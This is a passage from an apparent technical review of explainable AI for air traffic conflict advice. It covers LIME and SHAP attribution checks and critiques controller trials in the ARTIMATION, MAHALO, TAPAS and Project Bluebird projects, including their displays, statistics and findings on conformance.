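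When two methods disagree, they may be measuring different things. Near the no-fly zone, the gradients that Mehmeti and colleagues calculated ranked the zone's coordinates highest, although the zone never moved. Gradients estimate how the model's output would change if the zone moved slightly. SHAP, with background cases from the same simulation, would give those coordinates exactly zero, because it would replace them with identical values and the output wouldn't change.

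In other cases, disagreement between LIME and SHAP reveals a fault. For B at 5.5 degrees right, the wide LIME fit gives heading almost no weight, while SHAP gives it −2.8 NM compared with no change. The designer would then plot the miss distance and see that the curve is V-shaped. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods may have tested the same impossible traffic situations and made the same mistake.

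### An experiment on rounding one input

Conflict systems often simplify their inputs, for example by sorting headings into classes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test how such a step affects SHAP and LIME. The experiment used a random forest to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

Patel trained the model once and left it unchanged. The software then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age group. There were three, five or ten groups, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every version, three times with Kernel SHAP and five times with LIME. Repeated runs on the original ages showed how much each method's results varied on identical data.

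Grouping the ages changed the predicted class for only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people. But between 45 and 94 percent, depending on the grouping, had a large change in SHAP's value for age with no change of class. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95 percent of the differences between repeated SHAP runs. LIME's value for age moved more than its usual variation in only two of the six versions. However, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs, which could have hidden a real effect, so this doesn't show that LIME is more reliable.

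The rankings hardly changed. The median rank correlation with the original explanation was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found much less stable rankings, but their worst results came from a neural network, and they drew new background cases for each run. A designer shouldn't assume either result will hold for a conflict model.

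The SHAP values may have changed for a valid reason. In one version, all ages from 44 to 90 became 67, so the model received different information, and its predicted probabilities could shift without changing the predicted class. For conflict advice, a team that changes how it rounds headings should therefore check the explanations again, even if the advisories stay the same. LIME's R² would be a poor substitute for that check, because its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, even when the attribution for age had clearly moved.

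### Repairs and their limits

Many of these failures arguably come from the designer's poor choices rather than from SHAP itself. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the background should match the user's question. If the controller asks "Why this one and not mine?", the right reference is the controller's own plan, and the values in the last row of the table correctly divide the advisory's 5.2 NM advantage over right 15. But the system has to know what the plan was. Even then, the controller can't rely on the −0.6 for speed to decide whether to leave out the slowing.

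Interaction terms show where the −0.6 comes from. With right 15 as the reference, they are +3.0 NM for the heading alone, −3.4 for the speed alone and +5.5 for the combination, so slowing hurts the controller's plan but helps the system's. An engineer would find this useful, but a controller with a few minutes to act would have to work out what the three numbers mean together. The terms also still depend on the reference, and with "no change" as the reference, the combination term was −0.4.

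Better sampling reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. For the credit model with the unstable top-ranked input, a better way of choosing background cases cut the disagreement from 43 to 32 percent of pairs. Clustering the background cases made the runs agree much more closely, but Hwang and colleagues found that the top three inputs often differed from those obtained with the full background. No sampling method would help with the A and B table, because its values are already exact.

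Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: decide on the question, then run the model on cases that answer it. To find out whether the slowing is worthwhile, the software can calculate the miss distance for left 10 at 480 knots and show the controller 8.0 NM beside 10.1 NM. To find out whether a network's advice depends on C, it can move C in the simulator and see whether the advice changes. Neither test needs attribution weights, though somebody has to think of the question first. With dozens of inputs, an engineer can't test every change, but an attribution that has passed these checks is a reasonable guide to which changes to try first.

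## What controllers made of heat maps and storyboards

The checks on LIME and SHAP can catch a misleading explanation, but they don't show whether controllers find a correct one useful. In 2022, the ARTIMATION project studied whether its three displays were useful in a trial with 21 people at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The trial didn't include LIME or SHAP, which the project used on a separate tool for predicting delays. Two papers about the same 21 people reach opposite conclusions about whether the participants wanted to use the heat map.

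### How the trial worked

The 11 experts were seven ENAC instructors and four former controllers who had moved into research or training. They had worked as controllers for 15 years on average, and all but two had en-route experience. The 10 student controllers, aged 20 to 26, were about to leave for their first control centre. The tests ran from July to October 2022, according to CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, the EU's public record of the project.

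Hurter and colleagues built ten scenarios from traffic recorded in 2016. They placed the traffic in a fictional training sector and altered it to create conflicts. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and three controllers checked the difficulty.

For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic and then saw the system's solution on one of the three displays. The display stayed on the screen for 60 seconds, but participants could move on after 30. They then drew their own solution and answered three questions: whether the system's solution was easy to understand, whether they understood why the system had generated it, and whether they agreed with it.

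Each participant saw three conflicts with each display, the first as a warm-up. They then rated the display on 11 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers varied the order of displays and scenarios so that practice or fatigue wouldn't favour one display. Participants also wore an EEG headset, which records electrical activity in the brain, and gave an interview at the end.

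These conditions were much easier than live work. Participants had one conflict to think about, no pilots to talk to, and at least half a minute to study each display. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, call the trial a low-fidelity simulation. Cartocci and colleagues call the simulator high-fidelity. That may be true of the room and equipment, but watching a video and drawing a line make little use of them.

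### How experts and students rated the displays

Hurter and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood how the system had produced its advice. Both experts and students gave their highest average rating to the solution-only display, which gives no reasons. The experts' averages were 4.0 for the solution-only display, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, but these differences were not statistically significant. The students' averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. With both groups combined, the solution-only display scored significantly higher than the storyboard (p = 0.030). Students also reported significantly better understanding than experts (p = 0.018).

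These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they were right. A single white line with a few numbered orders is easy to follow, but someone can find it clear without knowing which alternatives the genetic algorithm rejected.

Hurter and colleagues also print a table of averages for each statement. The main ones are below, with one figure corrected from their earlier paper:

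| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
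| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use this tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the new interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

These averages probably come from only nine people, though the 2024 paper doesn't state the number. All but two of them could be averages of nine whole-number ratings. For example, 4.56 is 41 divided by 9, rounded, and whole-number ratings from 10, 11 or 21 people can't average 4.56. The trial's first report, published by Hurter and colleagues in 2022, supports this inference because it gives the same averages for nine experts tested in July. One of the two exceptions is the heat map's score for future use, which is 2.23 in the 2024 paper but 2.33, or 21 divided by 9, in the earlier one.

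The heat map and storyboard did not improve the nine experts' ratings of how well they understood why the system had generated a solution, which was what these displays were most directly meant to improve. The average ratings were about equal across all three displays, and identical in hard conflicts. The extra information made the solution itself seem harder to understand.

The table doesn't match the averages given above for all 11 experts. If the nine were among the 11, the other two would have had to rate the storyboard below 1, the bottom of the scale, to bring its average down to 3.2. The 3.2 may combine both questions about understanding, since the researchers merged them for their analysis.

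The displays differed most in acceptability, which combines the last two statements in the table. Across all 21 participants, the solution-only display was more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). Most of this difference came from the experts, who rated the solution-only display significantly higher than either alternative. The students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays, and they rated all three as more acceptable than the experts did.

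Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, although students trusted the advice more than experts did (p = 0.009). In 2022, Hurter and colleagues concluded from the first nine experts that more explanation increased trust and awareness of the situation. But those experts' average confidence ratings for the heat map and the solution-only display, 3.22 and 2.89, differed by a total of only three points across all nine people. The larger sample gives no good reason to believe that either explanation increased trust.

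Some of the other results are also weakly supported. Hurter and colleagues report about twenty significant differences and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The finding that the solution-only display was more usable than the storyboard (p = 0.049), for example, could easily be due to chance. The experts' dislike of the storyboard is better supported, because it appears in several ratings with much smaller p-values and in the interviews.

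### Which display they would choose

In the interviews, all 11 experts said they preferred the solution-only display, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. In the 2022 report, eight of nine experts preferred the solution-only display. If those nine were among the 11, the researchers must have later counted one expert's answer differently, perhaps that of the expert who liked both.

Six of the 10 students chose the solution-only display, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The 2024 paper also states that students generally favoured the heat map, and Cartocci and colleagues repeat this in 2026. This doesn't match the count. The students may have found the heat map more attractive but expected to work with the simpler display.

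Experts also agreed with the system's solutions less often than students did, most clearly with the heat map. They tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume that theirs was better. Students gave the two more equal weight. Hurter and colleagues consider this a sign that students trusted the system more, but that trust would be good only if the system's solutions were at least as good as the students' own.

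Familiarity probably helped the solution-only display. Participants said it resembled tools that en-route controllers already use, and they had little time to learn the other two. Hurter and colleagues accept that a short training session can't undo years of habit. The trial therefore shows what experienced controllers prefer when they first try the displays, and their preferences may differ after a month of using a heat map.

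### Time, clutter and complex conflicts

Experts mainly preferred the solution-only display because they could decide faster with it. One said that controllers have "one second" to understand a tool's proposal. The trial couldn't test this, because every participant had to look at every display for at least 30 seconds. The experts' concern about speed deserves weight because they know live work well, but it is a prediction, and nobody measured how long each display takes to read.

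The heat map also cluttered the screen. Participants said it could hide important information on the radar, and that overlapping coloured areas made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. Some of this is a fault of the particular design. The experts suggested highlighting the conflicting pair more clearly, which a designer could do while keeping the heat map.

The storyboard gave controllers too much to read. They warned of cognitive tunnelling, in which someone concentrates so hard on one thing that they lose track of everything else. A controller following the storyboard for aircraft A and B might not notice a third aircraft climbing towards them. Experts thought the storyboard would need a second screen, but that wouldn't reduce the time a controller spends looking away from the traffic.

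Most participants saw little use for AI advice when only two aircraft were in conflict. They thought the solution-only display could help with three or more, when finding any workable solution takes longer. But heat maps have the most overlapping areas and storyboards the most steps in those same conflicts, so both explanations were hardest to read when controllers were most willing to accept advice.

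Participants generally wanted the tools on demand, which would keep the screen clear but would not help a controller who feels sure of a bad solution.

### Using the heat map to find another solution

The students who liked the heat map mostly described it as a way to plan. It showed them where an aircraft could go and let them work out their own solution, including allowing for bad weather, which the algorithm might not take into account. One participant found an area on the map easier to remember than a number of degrees.

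These are good reasons to show controllers their options, but they have little to do with explaining the algorithm. A solution space diagram would offer some of the same benefits. The heat map may also leave out an unusual turn that a student needs when planning a route around a storm, because the algorithm hardly tried it.

The experts often disagreed with the algorithm about how many flights to change, which the coloured areas don't show. Experienced controllers said they sometimes make small changes to several flights so that no single flight bears the whole delay. The genetic algorithm tended to change fewer aircraft, as expected from scoring that penalises every extra order. Both solutions could be safe and lie entirely within the green areas, so the heat map would give the controller no reason to prefer one to the other. A line of text stating that the system had chosen the solution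 with the fewest orders would better explain why it differed from the controller's.

### Doubt, reliance and training

Most participants thought the system's solutions were good. But when a solution differed from their own, it made them think twice or doubt their plan, and students mentioned this more often than experts. One expert was reluctant to use someone else's solution, fearing they would be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly if something went wrong.

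Hurter and colleagues treat this doubt mainly as a drawback, since it takes time and could leave a controller behind the traffic. But it could also be an advisory's most useful effect. If a controller plans to turn B right 10 degrees and the system advises left 10, a moment of doubt may prevent a loss of separation. Whether doubt helps depends on how often the controller's plan is worse than the advice, and there are no figures on that from the trial.

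Participants also worried that controllers who come to trust a tool might follow its advice without checking it and lose their own skills over time. They wanted training and briefings to build trust before controllers used the tool on live traffic. Several experts said they would first need to know more about how the algorithm worked.

Participants viewed the explanations more favourably for training. They thought the more visual displays would help trainees understand and discuss the reasons for a solution, and that trainees could move to a simpler display for live work. They did not agree on which display would be best. Two experts warned that students who used the tool too early might copy its strategy before developing their own.

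Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a decision is urgent and using them in training, development and later review. Cocchioni and colleagues give similar advice. This is sensible given what the controllers said, but the trial did not compare training with the displays to training without them. CORDIS credits the project's method with reducing training time, but none of the three papers on the trial reports measuring this.

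### The disagreement over the heat map

In 2026, Cartocci and colleagues published a new analysis of the same 21 people, leaving out the storyboard. They merged the same two statements, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface, and called the result "willingness to use". The papers compare as follows:

| | Hurter and colleagues, 2024 | Cartocci and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
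| Displays in the analysis | All three | Solution only and heat map |
| Conflicts analysed per display | Two, after a warm-up | One, after a warm-up |
| Result for the two merged statements | Solution-only display rated higher (p = 0.033) | Heat map rated higher (p = 0.048) |
| EEG workload | Not reported | Lower with the heat map (p = 0.034) |

Cartocci and colleagues don't discuss the contradiction. They write that experts in the interviews favoured the solution-only display, and they cite the 2024 paper for details.

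The choice of conflicts can't easily explain the difference between the papers. Participants rated these two statements after they had finished with a display, so leaving out a conflict would not change their answers. Dropping the storyboard can't explain the difference either. It could change the p-value, but if the same people gave the same ratings, it couldn't put the heat map's average below the solution-only display's in one paper and above it in the other.

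The p-value of 0.048 shows only that the two displays differed. The tables in the 2026 paper give no average for either display, so they don't show on their own which one scored higher, but combined with the 2022 averages they strongly suggest an answer.

Let e be the experts' average rating of the heat map minus their average rating of the solution-only display, and let s be the same difference for the students. The analysis produces one statistic for the overall effect of the display, F = 4.453, and another for whether that effect differed between the groups, F = 0.657. With two groups and two displays, the ratio of these statistics is

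((e + s) / (e − s))² = 4.453 / 0.657 = 6.8.

Because this is greater than 1, e and s must have the same sign. Both groups in the 2026 data therefore gave the same display the higher average rating.

The 2022 averages show that the experts preferred the solution-only display to the heat map. For the two merged statements, the nine experts gave the solution-only display 3.50 on average and the heat map 2.50, a difference of nine points in total. The other two experts could each have favoured the heat map by at most four points, by giving it 5 and the solution-only display 1. Even then, the 11 experts together would have favoured the solution-only display by one point. If the experts preferred that display, the students' average must have favoured it too.

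This calculation assumes that the nine experts were among the 11, that the printed figures are right, and that both papers used the same answers and coded them the same way. If so, the 2026 paper reports the result in the wrong direction, perhaps because of a reversed label. The interviews also support this reading, since all 11 experts and six of the 10 students preferred the solution-only display. The 2024 result is therefore more credible, but only the individual ratings could show which is correct.

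Cartocci and colleagues direct readers to three records on Zenodo, a public data archive, numbered 7437564, 7437969 and 7437777. The description of the last one, ARTIMATION's *Heatmatrix and Heatmap Layers and Alternatives used in the Validation* (2022), lists the heat maps and the image layers behind them, but no questionnaire answers or EEG recordings. It also names a related dataset, 7437654, so the first number in the 2026 paper may have two digits swapped. The project's full validation report (ARTIMATION, 2022) is also on Zenodo, but access to the file is restricted, and the contradiction remains unresolved.

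### What the EEG measured

Cartocci and colleagues calculated workload by dividing the strength of theta waves at the front of the head by the strength of alpha waves further back. Theta tends to rise and alpha to fall as mental effort increases, so a higher ratio suggests a higher workload. They report that the ratio was lower with the heat map, by a similar amount for experts and students.

The difference was small compared with the variation among participants. The tables imply that the average ratio changed by about 0.17 between displays, while participants' ratios typically varied by about 0.68 around their group's average. The analysis also used only one conflict per display, although the 2024 paper describes two suitable ones. The 2026 paper doesn't explain this choice, which could have affected the EEG result but not the ratings.

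If someone reversed the labels of the two displays throughout the data, the workload result would be reversed too. A second EEG measure is some evidence against this. It compares alpha waves on the right and left of the forehead to estimate whether a person feels drawn towards something or wants to avoid it. It was higher for the heat map in the 2026 analysis, though not significantly (p = 0.070). In the 2024 paper, it was also highest for the heat map among students, again not significantly. If the error affected only the questionnaire, the workload result could still be correct.

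Even if the result is correct, it is hard to interpret. Participants may have made less effort because the heat map saved them from having to imagine alternatives, or because they found it confusing and stopped trying to understand it. The ratio can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't include the work of keeping track of the rest of the sector while reading an explanation, which was the experts' main worry.

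Hurter and colleagues used the second measure, EEG, to suggest that experts might accept the storyboard more readily than their answers implied. The experts' EEG responses tended to favour it over the solution-only display (p = 0.088), and the researchers argue that habit does not influence such immediate reactions. That is a weak basis for overruling 11 experts who had thought about their work and chosen the simpler display. Even if the experts did immediately like the storyboard, that would not make it quick enough to use.

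### Decisions that nobody scored

Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper reports whether any display made decisions faster or more accurate. Cartocci and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, but also suggest that tools like the heat map could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions. In both papers, the only evidence about performance is participants' own opinions, which did not differ significantly between displays.

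Participants drew a solution for every conflict after seeing the system's advice, and a researcher could use these drawings to compare the displays further. For each drawing, they could calculate the miss distance, check whether the solution caused a new conflict, and measure how closely it followed the advice. This would show whether the heat map led to safer solutions or only to different ones. The time at which participants moved on, between 30 and 60 seconds, would roughly indicate how long they wanted to look.

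The trial of these drawings still couldn't show whether an explanation helps controllers reject bad advice. Every advisory was the best solution the genetic algorithm had found, and the papers mention no deliberately poor ones. A display that persuaded controllers to accept every advisory would have done well in this trial.

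## What controllers made of solution spaces, conflict tables and displayed plans

The ARTIMATION trial varied the display but always showed the algorithm's best solution. MAHALO varied both the display and the advice, so its results, published in 2022, can show whether controllers respond more to an explanation or to advice that resembles their own. Two other projects, TAPAS and Project Bluebird, gave controllers different information and mostly recorded the controllers' comments on it.

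### How MAHALO varied the advice and the display

Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 16.5. The controllers first solved conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise an automated agent that did the routine work, such as accepting flights and handing them on. Once in each run, the agent found a conflict between two aircraft and advised a new heading for one of them.

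The advice came from a "personal" model of the individual controller, a model of the whole group, or an optimised model that did not use controllers' solutions. The display had three levels of transparency: a line showing the advised heading, the line plus a solution space diagram, and both of these plus text describing the solution and its target miss distance.

Every controller worked through all nine combinations in two conflicts, for 18 runs each. The tracks met at an angle of 68 degrees in conflict A and 134 degrees in conflict B. Controllers could accept the advisory, alter the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. Only the Swedish group could reject the advisory outright and deal with the other aircraft. The simulator then paused, and controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution, and how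 well they understood why the system had suggested it.

### What the extra information changed

The display level had no significant overall effect on agreement, workload, response time or how much controllers changed the target distance. Westin and colleagues had expected more information to improve controllers' reactions, but the trend was in the opposite direction.

The evidence on acceptance and understanding is less direct. For these ratings, the researchers used a test that compares all nine combinations at once, so a significant result shows only that some combinations differed. They report follow-up comparisons only between sources of advice at the same display level, not between displays.

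In Sweden's conflict A, when controllers saw only the line, the middle half of their ratings for understanding personal advisories ran from 5 to 6 on a six-point scale, so no display could have improved them much. Controllers had more trouble understanding the group model's advisories. The middle half of those ratings ran from 3 to 6 with the line alone, and from 3 to 5.3 both with the diagram and with the diagram and text. In conflict B, controllers found the optimised advisories harder to understand, and the text didn't help there either. The extra information therefore seems to have helped little, even with the advisories that controllers found harder.

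One likely reason is that it didn't address what puzzled the controllers. A controller who wondered why the system had turned one aircraft and not the other would find no answer in the diagram or the text.

The task may also have been too easy for an explanation to matter. Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same level, and each controller handled each conflict nine times. The simulator's support tools were modelled on those at Maastricht and included one for checking separation, so controllers could probably find the miss distance without the text. The results are therefore a poor guide to explaining advice about five aircraft in a crowded sector.

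The trial also found no sign that the fuller displays slowed controllers down, which was the ARTIMATION experts' main worry. But it had so few participants that it could easily have missed a delay of a few seconds.

### Why the target distance mattered

The source of the advice had clearer effects, but they differed between the two countries and the two conflicts:

| | Italy, conflict A | Italy, conflict B | Sweden, conflict A | Sweden, conflict B |
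|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distance of optimised advisory | 6.6 NM | 7.7 NM | 10.7 NM | 10.5 NM |
| Advice with the highest agreement | Optimised | No overall difference | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |
| Advice whose distance controllers changed least | Optimised | No overall difference | Personal | Personal and group |

In Italy's conflict A, controllers preferred a model that used no information about them to the one meant to imitate them. This is weaker evidence against conformance than it looks, because the researchers based each personal advisory on a pattern in the controller's own solutions and had only six solutions to each conflict. A few controllers were very consistent, for example always turning the same aircraft to the right behind the other. Most varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the miss distance, so no single advisory could match them reliably.

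The ratings confirm that the match was poor. When Italian controllers saw only the line in conflict A, they rated the personal advisory as less like their own solution than the optimised one (p = 0.005). Conflict A therefore shows that the personal advisory failed to conform, not that controllers disliked conforming advice. In all three cases where agreement differed overall, controllers agreed most with the advice they found most like their own. This supports the case for conformance, although controllers gave both ratings in the same pause, and accepting an advisory may have inclined them to call it similar.

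The changes controllers made to the advisories are better evidence because they are actions. In Italy's conflict A, controllers changed the distance by an average of 0.54 NM for optimised advisories and 1.62 NM for personal ones. In Sweden's conflict A, the order reversed: 2.02 NM for optimised advisories and 0.70 NM for personal ones. By then, the researchers had given the optimised model other options to choose from, and it intervened later and aimed for a much wider margin.

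Westin and colleagues then split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual miss distance was to the optimised advisory's target. The closer half generally reacted better, especially when the text stated the target. In Italy's conflict B, with the text on the screen, the median controller in the closer half left the distance unchanged, while the median in the other half changed it by 2.57 NM. The researchers think the text made it easier for controllers to compare the target with the margin they preferred, and that those who found a mismatch then corrected it.

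That is plausible but not well established. Seven measures, three displays and four sets of data allowed 84 comparisons between the halves, of which about four would be significant by chance. The paper reports 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction. The halves were also barely distinct at the boundary. In Italy's conflict B, the closer half differed from the target by less than 1.0 NM and the other half by more than 1.1 NM.

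In the same conflict, more information raised agreement with the group model's advisories but lowered it for the personal and optimised ones. This doesn't fit well with the interpretation that controllers were comparing the target with their own preference, since that should have raised agreement with the personal advisories. Perhaps it didn't because the personal advisories were such rough imitations, but the trial can't confirm that.

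### The conflict table in TAPAS

The European Commission said that TAPAS explained decisions as the system made them. That description fits the project's tool for traffic planners better than its tool for conflicts, which had no component for explaining its network. Valle and colleagues assumed controllers would have little time for explanations and gave them the facts about each conflict instead.

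The main display was a table listing the aircraft, their levels, when the conflict would begin, peak and end, and any earlier clearance that had caused it. A red bar showed severity, calculated by adding a score for the remaining separation to a score for how fast the aircraft were closing. A drawback of adding the scores is that a slow encounter with little separation can get the same bar as a fast one with more separation. A second table ranked possible clearances by how likely they were to solve the conflict, and a 3D map showed the trajectories.

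Controllers from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation provider, used the system for three days in Madrid. They handled recorded traffic from 2019 in two sectors above 34,500 feet, one sector at a time, and gave instructions to a person playing the pilots. This setup was closer to live work than watching a video or using a simulator that pauses for questions, but the results are harder to weigh because Valle and colleagues summarise what users said without giving scores or counts.

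Users learned the system quickly and understood the conflicts and proposed solutions, though they didn't always agree with the ranking. They said they mainly needed five things:

- which flights were in conflict
- how long they had
- the separation at the CPA
- the best solution
- when the aircraft should return to its planned route

Apart from the first, these all concern the outcome of doing nothing or of acting on the advice. None concerns how the network chose.

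The 3D map was of little use because it repeated what the radar screen already showed. Users preferred to see a single solution, with the others available on request. The table began on a second screen and later moved onto the radar display. Users valued this move because they no longer had to look away from the traffic. The ARTIMATION experts had suggested a second screen for the storyboard, but the users' response is a good reason to avoid one.

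Some complaints were about the advice itself. Controllers wanted the system to respect an aircraft's maximum altitude and to prefer descending a flight that was due to descend anyway. More explanation would not have fixed these faults, but it might have exposed them sooner.

### How needs changed with automation

TAPAS tested three levels of automation. The controller initiates every action at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, the system carries out its own solutions and the controller monitors it. Controllers considered levels 1 and 2 workable but were divided about level 3, since people who only monitor may lose the skill they need when the system fails. At level 3, they wanted training in how to take back control and a warning when the system malfunctioned.

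The researchers also made the system malfunction at level 3. Controllers noticed every time and solved the remaining conflicts themselves. Valle and colleagues expected this from well-trained people, and a three-day trial can't show how the same controllers would cope after years of monitoring.

Users concluded that they needed little or no further explanation of conflict advice. Their opinion deserves weight because they had used the system under realistic time pressure, but they had never seen an explanation of the network's choices and could only guess how useful one would be.

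The planners had seen explanations of their system, which assigned delays to flights the day before departure. A decision tree trained to imitate the system's network gave arguments for each decision and for the alternative. The planners considered these explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They also said that the tool showed far more detail than they would consult during operations, such as how the solution developed at each step, though this detail could be useful for training and certification. Planning is a different task, but planners working a day ahead have more time to read than controllers do, so if they would not use this detail, controllers probably would not either.

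Planners already rely on an algorithm called CASA, which assigns delays without showing its reasons, and they trust it because it works. A British controller described a similar experience with automatic conflict alerts in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026). Controllers were nervous when the alerts were introduced, then gained confidence as they learned how often the predictions were right and in which situations they were wrong. Knowing when the predictions are wrong is more useful for appropriate reliance, and it takes time to learn. Valle and colleagues add that one bad failure can quickly destroy such trust.

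### Thinking aloud about Hawk and Falcon

Ratings and debriefings reveal little about how a controller uses a display from moment to moment. In Project Bluebird's study, Procter and colleagues had controllers comment aloud as they watched two agents, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon, run a simulated sector. Circles marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant, and Falcon's display also showed the agent's plans.

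The circles helped controllers see that Hawk was being too cautious. It had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching it up from behind. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by 1 NM every five minutes. If the aircraft had been 15 NM apart, the gap would have taken 50 minutes to shrink to 5 NM. Without the circle to show them where the mistake was, they might have seen an odd clearance and had to guess at the cause.

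The circles helped less when Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading long after it could have returned to its own route. Controllers saw that this was poor practice but couldn't work out why Hawk did it. Marking relevant traffic shows what an agent took into account, but not whether a rule is missing or is applied at the wrong time.

Controllers saw the value of Falcon's complete plans but found them hard to interpret. One said that Hawk showed immediately what was relevant, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was a lot to take in. Procter and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Falcon's complexity.

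Falcon's style of control may be just as important. Carvell and colleagues, who had instructors assess both agents, report that Hawk's rules came partly from interviews with experts, so its techniques look familiar. Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Controllers may have found Hawk easier to understand because it worked more like they do. Hawk was both simpler and more conventional than Falcon, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

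Controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good practice, and their trust dropped as they saw the same weakness again. The instructors' assessments suggest that these doubts were reasonable rather than a sign that transparency had failed. In January 2025 neither agent met the standard for safety, controlling or planning, and only Falcon met it for coordination. By August a revised Hawk had passed everything except safety. Neither agent let aircraft lose separation in the assessed runs, but both sometimes relied on nothing going wrong. If the agents that the controllers watched had such weaknesses, it was appropriate for a display to lower trust in them.

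Procter and colleagues conclude that marking relevant aircraft can make an agent explainable. Their preliminary findings support only the narrower claim that the circles prompted useful questions from controllers who had no traffic to manage and were free to watch and talk. Nobody watched the same runs without the circles, so the study can't show how many faults the controllers would have found anyway.

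Developers also need to check a display like this against the agent itself. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which sets out how to assure the project's simulated airspace, treats accurate explanation of an agent's plans as a property that developers must demonstrate. What counts as relevant differs between agents, so developers have to check each one. Experts can judge whether they would have marked the same aircraft, but this only measures agreement with controllers, because an agent could mark all the right aircraft and still base its clearance on something else.

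### Matching the controller or explaining the advice

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from MAHALO that the greatest benefits come from personalised advice with little transparency. They write that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing.

The best support comes from MUFASA, an earlier project that imitated controllers by replaying their own solutions disguised as automated advice. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested this on 16 controllers. The controllers accepted the replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. The experiment varied traffic complexity and conformance (whether the advice matched the controller's own solution), but it didn't compare the effect of either with that of an explanation.

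TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 24 percent, even though the advice exactly matched their own solutions. They may solve the same conflict differently from day to day, as most of the MAHALO controllers did, or they may distrust advice from any source, including a colleague. Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, looking at consistency, bias against the source and how the interface presented the problem. In a smaller experiment, *Automation transparency and personalized decision support*, nine trainees favored matching advice by about the usual margin, but the difference was not significant, and nine people are too few to show much either way.

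MAHALO is the only one of these projects to compare conformance with transparency directly, and its final summary is more cautious than the guidelines. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* reports that personalisation affected controllers' responses, but not always in the same direction. In TAPAS, by contrast, controllers tended to accept any solution that solved the conflict, even if they would have chosen a different one. Time pressure may explain the difference, since busy controllers have less reason to replace a workable clearance with one they prefer.

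The usual objection to conformance is that it gives up solutions better than the controller's. Suppose one controller prefers a miss distance of 6 NM between A and B, and another prefers 10 NM. A system that matched their preferences would advise turning B left 6 degrees for the first controller and 14 degrees for the second. If B held either turn for five minutes and then rejoined its route at the same angle, the 6-degree turn would add about 0.4 NM to the flight and the 14-degree turn about 2.4 NM. Matching the second controller therefore adds about 2 NM more than matching the first, but gives the second controller a margin they are comfortable with. That margin may be worth the extra distance for one flight but not for a thousand flights a day.

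MAHALO didn't report the extra distance flown, so its results don't show how large this drawback is. Its optimised advice wasn't obviously better, either. The model was supposed to avoid losses of separation while keeping aircraft close to their routes, yet in Sweden it aimed for more than 10 NM of separation. In conflict B, with the text on the screen, controllers in the half furthest from that target reduced the separation by a median of 3.24 NM. That would still have left about 7 NM, and probably a shorter route. By the model's own criteria, many of these controllers may have improved on its advice.

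The objection is stronger when the controller's habit is unsafe or the best solution is unfamiliar. A system that only imitates controllers can never correct their mistakes or teach them a new technique. Cocchioni and colleagues' joint guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION report that users had rejected valid solutions simply because the solutions didn't match their own strategy. Every MAHALO advisory turned one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. CORDIS also warns that such advice may steer controllers towards one way of solving the problem.

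Cocchioni and colleagues are enthusiastic about personalisation but advise against making imitation the main goal. They want systems to look for the best solution, take the controller's preferences into account where appropriate, and explain any difference between the two. The target distance is the most practical preference to start with, because a controller could set it directly and no network would have to learn it from six examples. The designer would need to fix a lower limit so that nobody could set the target as low as 5.1 NM.

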